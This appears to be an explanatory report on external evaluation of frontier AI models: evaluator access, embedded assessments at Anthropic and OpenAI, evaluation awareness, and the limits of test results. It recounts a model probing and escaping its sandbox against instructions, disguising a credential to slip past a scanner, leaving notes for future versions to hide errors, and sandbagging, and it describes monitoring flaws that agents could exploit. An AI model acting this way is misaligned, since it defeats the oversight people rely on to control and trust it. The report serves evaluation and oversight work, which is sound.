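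Anthropic used probes, which are simple detectors applied to activations, to detect awareness that Mythos Preview didn't express. It built them by comparing the model's activations on contrasting sets of prompts. Using the probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unexpressed awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model wrote down. It later used natural language autoencoders, another method for turning activations into text, and found signs of unexpressed awareness 16% of the time.

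Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's activations, helpful-only versions of the model, and the developer's own tools for suppressing evaluation awareness. As a general rule, it wants them to have whatever access the developer's internal evaluators had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but the rule is reasonable because someone who can't look at activations can't properly check a favourable result that depends on them.

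How reliable the detectors are is much less clear. Nobody has an independent record of what a model "really" recognised, so the 6.5% can't be compared with a true figure. If a detector catches a fraction s of real cases and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then the true rate p follows from the observed rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detectors catch 90% of real cases (s = 90%). If their false-alarm rate is 1%, an observed rate of 6.5% implies a true rate of about 6.2%. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the true rate is about 1.8%, and if it is 6.5%, there might be no real cases. These error rates are made up, but without measured ones, readers can't tell whether the published figure is accurate. It could be a large overestimate, or an underestimate if the detectors miss many cases.

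The suppression experiments are stronger evidence because researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect. But suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so the model might misbehave for an unrelated reason. A careful experimenter would also suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength and compare the results.

For now, inspecting a model's internals can give evaluators good reason to doubt a reassuring test result, but they can't use it to certify that the model has no hidden awareness or bad intentions. Outside evaluators could help measure how reliable these inspections are if developers let them. For example, a developer could train a hidden tendency into some copies of a model, leave other copies alone, and see how often an outside team tells them apart.

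### Theft, trade secrets, cost and delay

Deeper access creates risks for developers. Someone who can see a model's log probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and someone who can see its activations and gradients might be able to recover some of its weights. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry trade secrets between them without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think developers can keep these risks low by leaving the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site.

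Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. When they test a model through the developer's servers, the developer can usually see these questions and could train future models on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that this makes it harder to trust an evaluation's independence or its results.

In a summer 2026 pilot, AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights or showing Google its questions. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read. AVERI and Google approved the software beforehand, then sent in the questions and weights in encrypted form. According to MINT Research's account of the technical report, the pilot needed under 5% extra computing, and most of the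 cost was in legal agreements and code review. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's software, though, and Google's own services helped to verify that the enclave was genuine. The model was also small enough for a single chip, which no frontier model is likely to be.

Cost is a weak objection for the richest developers. Even AAL-3, at several million dollars a year, would cost a small fraction of the $1 billion or more that Anthropic expects to spend on its work with Accenture. Staff time is scarcer than money, and staff would have to build the secure systems and answer the evaluators' questions.

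Delay is the most serious commercial drawback. Twenty business days is about a month, and some developers release models only a few months apart. The model may also change during that month, leaving evaluators to test a version that nobody will use. Evaluators can avoid much of this by working during training instead of waiting for the final version. They would then need only a short check before release to confirm that their earlier findings still held.

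### From one claim to the access it requires

Suppose a developer claims that its model "does not help a novice make a pathogen". The evaluator first has to find out whether this means that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but safeguards stop novices from using it. The developer should also specify what counts as help, and compared with what. Saving a novice an hour in the library is different from getting them past a step they could not have managed alone.

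To test a claim about what a model can do, an evaluator needs a helpful-only version with the classifiers switched off. They also need the model's written reasoning, to tell whether it can't do a task or is refusing to. If customers can train the model further, or someone might steal its weights, the evaluator should train it on relevant biology data and test it again. Information about the training data helps them decide where to look. If the developer removed dangerous biology only from English texts, for example, the evaluator should ask in other languages. They need activations only if they suspect that the model is concealing knowledge. AL2 covers all of this except the activations and the detailed data breakdown.

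If the model has the ability, the claim depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator needs different access. They have to attack the complete product, preferably knowing how its classifiers work and what triggers them. Because the claim now also depends partly on how the company deploys the model, they need company records to check whether some customers have a version with fewer restrictions and whether the settings under test match those in use.

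Even with complete access, an evaluator would need a trial with novices, like the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, to measure how much the model helps real people. Twenty business days is far too short to run one. An honest evaluator might conclude that the model gives expert-level answers, that the safeguards withstood three weeks of attacks, and that the benefit to a novice is unknown.

### Why access is not yet evidence

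Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access. Evaluators need a clear claim to test, a method that would reveal a problem if there were one, and enough time to use it to turn what they can access into evidence.

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had unusually good access, but their findings were still limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had much worse judgment than people. They could reconstruct much of what the agents involved in the attack did, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so they couldn't explain why OpenAI had ended up with such agents.

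Broader access can make results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to many agents working together, adds more sources of variation at each step. An evaluator with access to all of a company's agents can run more realistic tests than one with access to a single model, but will find it harder to tell what caused a particular result.

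Evaluators can make their reports more useful by listing what they asked to see and didn't get, and which conclusions this affects. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields already do.

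## What happens when evaluators work inside the companies?

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models remotely, shortly before release. These tests can reveal a good deal about a model, but not how the developer uses and supervises it internally, including which systems its agents can reach and whether anyone reads the alarms. Embedded evaluators work inside the company to examine these practices.

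### Why evaluators moved inside

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. They appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

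Other problems appear during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. A test of the finished model might miss this behavior.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that many risks from internal deployment depend on a company's live systems. If a developer built a copy of those systems for a remote evaluator, the evaluator would have trouble checking that it matched the original, and the copy would go out of date as the company changed its models, tools and permissions. Evaluators on site can examine the real systems, ask about anything odd and compare what the company tells them with what they see.

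Embedding can also be safer for the developer. Remote access to a model's internals usually means sending credentials over the internet, and anyone who stole them might copy the weights or remove safety controls. An evaluator in a locked room with a company laptop is a smaller risk, so the developer can give them deeper access. Charnock and colleagues consider this access the main benefit of embedding, and much of the rest of their case depends on it.

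METR tried an intermediate arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. But it relied heavily on them for facts about their internal use of AI, and the companies decided which non-public facts could appear in the report.

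### One researcher at Anthropic

In March 2026 METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was a flaw in how the system identified the source of activity, which could make some agents' work much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

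The pilot is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find problems other tests can't. The flaw was in the company's systems, so questioning the model would not have revealed it. The pilot is much weaker evidence about how good Anthropic's monitoring is overall, because one person examined only part of it, and nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

A second evaluator would help to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one evaluator finds 8 flaws and another, working separately, finds 6, of which 3 are the same. The second evaluator has found 3 of the first one's 8, so a rough guess is that the second evaluator finds 3/8 of all flaws. If 6 flaws are 3/8 of the total, the total is 16. Together the evaluators have found 11, which leaves about 5 undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, because two people tend to find the same easy flaws. This is a practical reason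 to have several teams test the same system, even though it seems wasteful when evaluators are scarce.

### Two engagements at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. Mother Jones reports that the investigators initially had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

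Working inside the company gave the investigators some advantages. Charnock and colleagues report that they asked OpenAI to explain how it had assembled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts to fill gaps in what they had first received. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, so they couldn't rerun part of the incident under different conditions.

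Relying on AI agents for much of the analysis was another weakness. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. With more days on site, the investigators could have read more of the material themselves, but they would still have lacked those methods.

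Around the same time, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one vulnerability they found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents escape their security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

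OpenAI received a 61-page report from this review, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what the company had removed, so readers can't judge how serious the omitted material was.

All this work was small in scale. The Anthropic pilot took one person about 15 working days, and the Hugging Face investigation took at most 18 working days (three people for six days each). The agreements that followed in the autumn are much larger. Apollo Research's six people could put in about 500 working days at OpenAI over four months, and METR's six roughly 1,400 at Anthropic over a year.

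### What the companies agreed to in the autumn

In the days before Anthropic's mid-October announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is in this tier and has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as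 Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It has no tiers, and the terms differ for each of its four assessors. The table below is based on the announcements by OpenAI, Transluce and Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and on Reuters' account of Anthropic's announcement. The entry on contact with Anthropic's staff comes from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. A dash marks an unclear term.

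| | Scope | Length | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control in training, tests or internal use, and whether this would be detectable | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | — |
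| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | — | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Researchers who can provide context | One report; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information; nothing on internal-only models | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
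| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training | — | — | Will publish findings as the work progresses | — |

OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle that METR will carry out another, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

At Anthropic, METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Excluding customer data is unlikely to hide much about the risks of internal deployment. Excluding the architecture matters more, because the architecture affects whether a model reasons in words that people can read. If a developer adopted a design that moved more of the reasoning out of the written text, monitoring the chain of thought would catch less. METR might notice the effects in its tests, but without knowing the architecture, it would find it harder to explain them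 or warn about them early.

The most important restriction on Apollo concerns what employees say. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee's remark may be mistaken. But OpenAI also decides which records Apollo can see, so Apollo could have difficulty establishing a true and embarrassing fact without the company's help.

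Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore omit the kind of model that embedding evaluators was supposed to open to outside scrutiny. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the complete report and can act on it, but the public won't be able to judge whether the committee should have acted.

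The new terms are still better than those of the summer review, in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September, after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to this.

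Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the staff's Slack messages. Apollo can interview employees, but its assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. A real employee could ask any colleague questions and would also learn a lot without asking.

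Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that none of the four assignments involves checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The assignments cover models, monitoring and tests. That work is valuable, but a company could have excellent tests and still ignore their results when a release was due. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

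OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro, OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks only for independent assessment.

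The critics are right that the terms fall short of the pledge. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI had to work out many details for itself, but "employee-like" was Altman's own phrase, and employees can generally talk to their colleagues. It is harder to say whether OpenAI is retreating from the pledge or moving slowly towards it. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's scope extremely narrow, also thinks these are reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a roughly eight-week assessment in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the alignment evaluations and information on how their results affect decisions to release a model. If it goes ahead as described, it will be good evidence for OpenAI's account. Knowing how the company uses its test results would also answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint.

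### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the announcement of the programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. The dispute over the dismissals is partly about what an employee may tell an outside evaluator.

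OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

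The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

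In a joint letter, the three fired researchers said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their contacts with outsiders. They also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI architectures that are harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they urged the company to keep its commitment to embedded auditors and preserve open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

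Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers can't prove what its motives were. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Six weeks later OpenAI announced METR as one of its four assessors, so that fear has not come true, at least not in full. But Balesni says that the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

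The dismissals could make embedded evaluation less useful even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who learns of a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over their handling of information, and that two of them say the stated reason involved contact with evaluators. Without knowing what they did, the employee can't tell which conversations are safe, so the easiest choice is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues, which is less exact than a written rule but makes silence less attractive.

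### The seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues list seven things a developer and an evaluator should agree on beforehand: what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious concern. On most of these, METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to the recommendations than OpenAI's pilots are.

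They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. METR's assignment at Anthropic is broad enough to cover all three. OpenAI's assessors concentrate on alignment, with some work on monitoring. None of their assignments centres on security controls and permissions, although agents escaped a restricted test environment in the Hugging Face attack. The summer review also found a weakness in this area, so it is surprising to leave it until later.

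Evaluators need access to systems, people and documents, and Charnock and colleagues want developers to give reasons when they refuse a request for it. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, though this arrangement doesn't require OpenAI to explain them.

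OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce differ most from what Charnock and colleagues recommend in the length and timing of visits. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents, and regard periodic visits as a stopgap. The pilots have fixed lengths, and OpenAI knows when they begin. It could be unusually careful for six weeks because visitors were there, without meaning to deceive anyone. Even accurate findings soon go out of date. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring while METR and Redwood were reviewing it, so the summary they published in October described a system that had since changed. Evaluators who stay can test the fixes, which METR and Redwood had not been able to do by then.

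The terms have to protect the developer as well. Evaluators may overhear information unrelated to their assignment and could take it to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate workspaces, company devices, logs of what evaluators look at, and a waiting period before they can work for a rival. They point out that an evaluator under these restrictions may be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who can often move straight to another developer.

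Legal exposure is harder to manage. A court once made the bank Capital One hand over a report that a security consultant had written for it about a data breach. An evaluator's notes might likewise end up in court, which is not a remote possibility for OpenAI, since California sued it in November. A developer that voluntarily admits evaluators could therefore create evidence against itself, while a more secretive rival creates none. Charnock and colleagues mention one remedy, an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would probably persuade more companies to take part, but it would make the published reports much less informative. If companies could withdraw whenever the findings were bad, the published reports would be favourable whether or not the companies were safe.

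Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report published at least every quarter, followed by the developer's plan for dealing with the recommendations. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet that pace while the pilot lasts. Few findings from the new arrangements have appeared. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and the NPR story mentions a recent outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development, which caused concern among researchers. Transluce's work at OpenAI runs from early December until about mid-January, so the first substantial test of OpenAI's redaction rules will probably come in 2027.

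OpenAI gives Transluce a good route for raising serious concerns. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend for now, and they name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the body that could play a similar role at Anthropic. As the practice matures, they also want evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

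### How far does the comparison with bank examiners hold?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators place permanent inspectors. The comparison is partly apt, because METR's staff have desks and continuing access, and they can learn over months how the company works instead of relying on a prepared presentation.

One obvious difference is the number of evaluators. Jacob Krell, whose doubts about a six-person team came up earlier, also argues in Global Security Mag that evaluators who can see everything an employee can see have as much to read as an employee. Evaluators trying to keep up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests will leave some of that material unread. He wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

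OpenAI's pilots resemble the European Central Bank's on-site inspections of banks, which follow a scope and timetable set in advance and give inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. OpenAI's approval of individual assessors also has a precedent. States must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to their nuclear facilities, partly to protect industrial secrets. So a limited scope and vetted staff don't by themselves make an inspection worthless.

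But those inspectors answer to bodies that the inspected party doesn't control, and they have legal authority. An examiner of a US national bank can look into all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed access. The law also sets conflict-of-interest rules for bank examiners. Certain senior US examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, whereas OpenAI wrote the cooling-off rules for its own assessors.

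Bank examiners' reports on individual banks are also normally confidential, but supervision can still work because the regulator can order a bank to change its practices. An embedded evaluator can't order a developer to do anything. If the developer's management and board both disregard a finding, the evaluator's main remaining means of influence is to publish it, so limits on publication weaken an evaluator much more than they would a bank examiner.

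## Does passing its tests show that a model is safe?

No, passing shows only that the testers didn't find a danger, although a single successful attack in a test does prove that a model can attack. Torchbearer Community, a group that prepares people to take part in AI policy, concludes from this that if nobody worries until an outside tester finds something, the burden of proof falls on the testers, whereas the makers of drugs and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before selling them.

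Passing a test is still evidence that a model is safe, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to catch a dangerous model. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous and that a safe model always passes. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 5%. If it catches 10%, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%.

Bad results can mislead too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences. But acting on a false alarm mostly delays a developer, which is less serious than the risk of releasing a dangerous model after a false all-clear.

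### How many failures can a clean record hide?

As in behaviour evaluations, a model that completes n test runs without failing could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean runs, it could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. If people used it a million times a day, it could fail up to 1,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 3 million clean runs. The acceptable rate depends on how serious the failure is, since a company can tolerate a thousand clumsy answers a day but not one attack a day on a hospital.

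Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when the developer has retested after earlier failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without failing. But a developer whose model fails will usually adjust it and test again. If ten successive versions all had that failure rate, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed, and the developer would release that version.

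The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. Evaluators often run one scenario many times, so independence is doubtful. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent runs, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 10%.

A mismatch between the tests and real use is a worse problem because running more of the same tests doesn't fix it. A model might delete files only when it works overnight and nobody answers its questions. If 5% of real jobs are like this and none of the tests are, the model could pass all 3,000 tests (or 3 million) and still fail in every one of those jobs, which would be 50,000 failures in a million uses. Criminals increase the mismatch because they look for inputs that make the model fail instead of sending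 typical ones.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell tests from real use, the mismatch may be exactly what determines its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and recognises a share r of its tests. Then:

rate seen in tests = true rate × (1 − r)

If the model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as 1 in 10,000. Such a model has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 runs without a failure, instead of 5%, because only about 300 of the runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The table shows how many failures are still possible when a model that recognises tests has a clean record, assuming that people use it a million times a day and that it never mistakes real use for a test.

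| Clean runs | Possible failures a day if the model recognises no tests | Possible failures a day if it recognises 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 10 |

Evaluators first noticed this ability by accident. In 2024, while searching a long text for a planted sentence, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, have since measured the ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, then asked each of the 12 models questions about them, such as whether the user seemed to have an actual problem to solve.

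The resulting score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. Neither they nor earlier researchers have tested that assumption. Small differences between models' scores also mean little. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, so a model's score depended partly on whose conversations represented real use. The real-use records came from public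 sources and may not resemble what any one company's customers do.

Training can make models more likely to suspect, without being prompted, that they are being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run, and Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a rate of about 9% in one alignment evaluation of the later Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

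A model's written output gives only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test, so Anthropic also looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that it found them in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share them. If a model misbehaved only when it showed no such sign, a test with a 26% recognition rate would understate the true failure rate by about a quarter, which is far less than the tenfold error in the example above.

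The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's sense of being tested. The effects differed between models in both direction and size. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, models suspected a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model kept acting on what it saw. These figures cover dangerous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. Most of the suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

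At those rates, if the model suspected a test in a fifth of its episodes, its overall unsafe rate would be 36%, compared with 39% if it never suspected one. Even that gap may not be due to suspicion, since an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

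Nobody has shown that a current model hides nine-tenths of its misbehaviour from testers. The trend is still worrying, because newer models are better at recognising tests and evaluators have no agreed way to correct for this. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, is more pessimistic. In a statement quoted by NPR, he wrote that in situations where models believe nobody is watching, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them". Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are nonetheless among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. Both could be right, since the alternatives to testing may be even weaker.

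### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers will always have less opportunity than users to discover what a model can do. Before release, a few specialists have days or weeks with it (SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra), while after release millions of people may experiment with it for years. Neilon (2024) notes in *From Crisis to Control* that users have drawn new abilities out of released models through better prompts, unexpected uses and connections to other software. He concludes that tests before release may significantly underestimate a model's abilities.

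A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Evaluators try to detect this by checking whether its score jumps after further training or a change of instructions. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) still listed sandbagging among the risks that needed better tests.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. According to Torchbearer Community, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 after finding that frontier models could reproduce parts of it from memory. OpenAI's audit also found errors that made models look worse than they are. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still have scored well below 100%.

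In a safety test, errors that lower a model's score are more dangerous than errors that raise it, because they make a capable model look harmless. They also occur outside programming tests. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked a test of general knowledge and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. When the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer loses marks. Developers don't rely on this test to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon, but it shows how long mistakes can persist in a widely used benchmark.

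### Dangers that nobody thought to test for

Evaluators can only build tests for harms that someone has imagined. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Anticipating misuse is especially hard for frontier models because their capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software used with them.

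OpenAI's July 2026 report on its long-running model has the clearest examples of failures that tests missed. In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, blocked the submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its work.

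Earlier models had stopped at that point. A test that ended after half an hour would have shown the new model staying inside its sandbox too. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner could not detect it whole. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. As OpenAI points out, each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result, so a test that judges one action at a time can miss the problem.

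The model in these cases need not have recognised a test or hidden its intentions. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which would be enough to make their behaviour deteriorate after a short test had ended. After OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, the model stayed within them for longer. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

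OpenAI could also fairly claim that its process worked, since it caught the failures while few people were using the model. This supports treating tests before deployment as one safeguard among several, and developers have proposed others to make up for what the tests miss.

### Safety margins and models too weak to be dangerous

Developers can compensate for weak tests by requiring safeguards well before a model reaches the capabilities they fear. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no testing team can get as much out of a model as internet users will, so developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for the difference.

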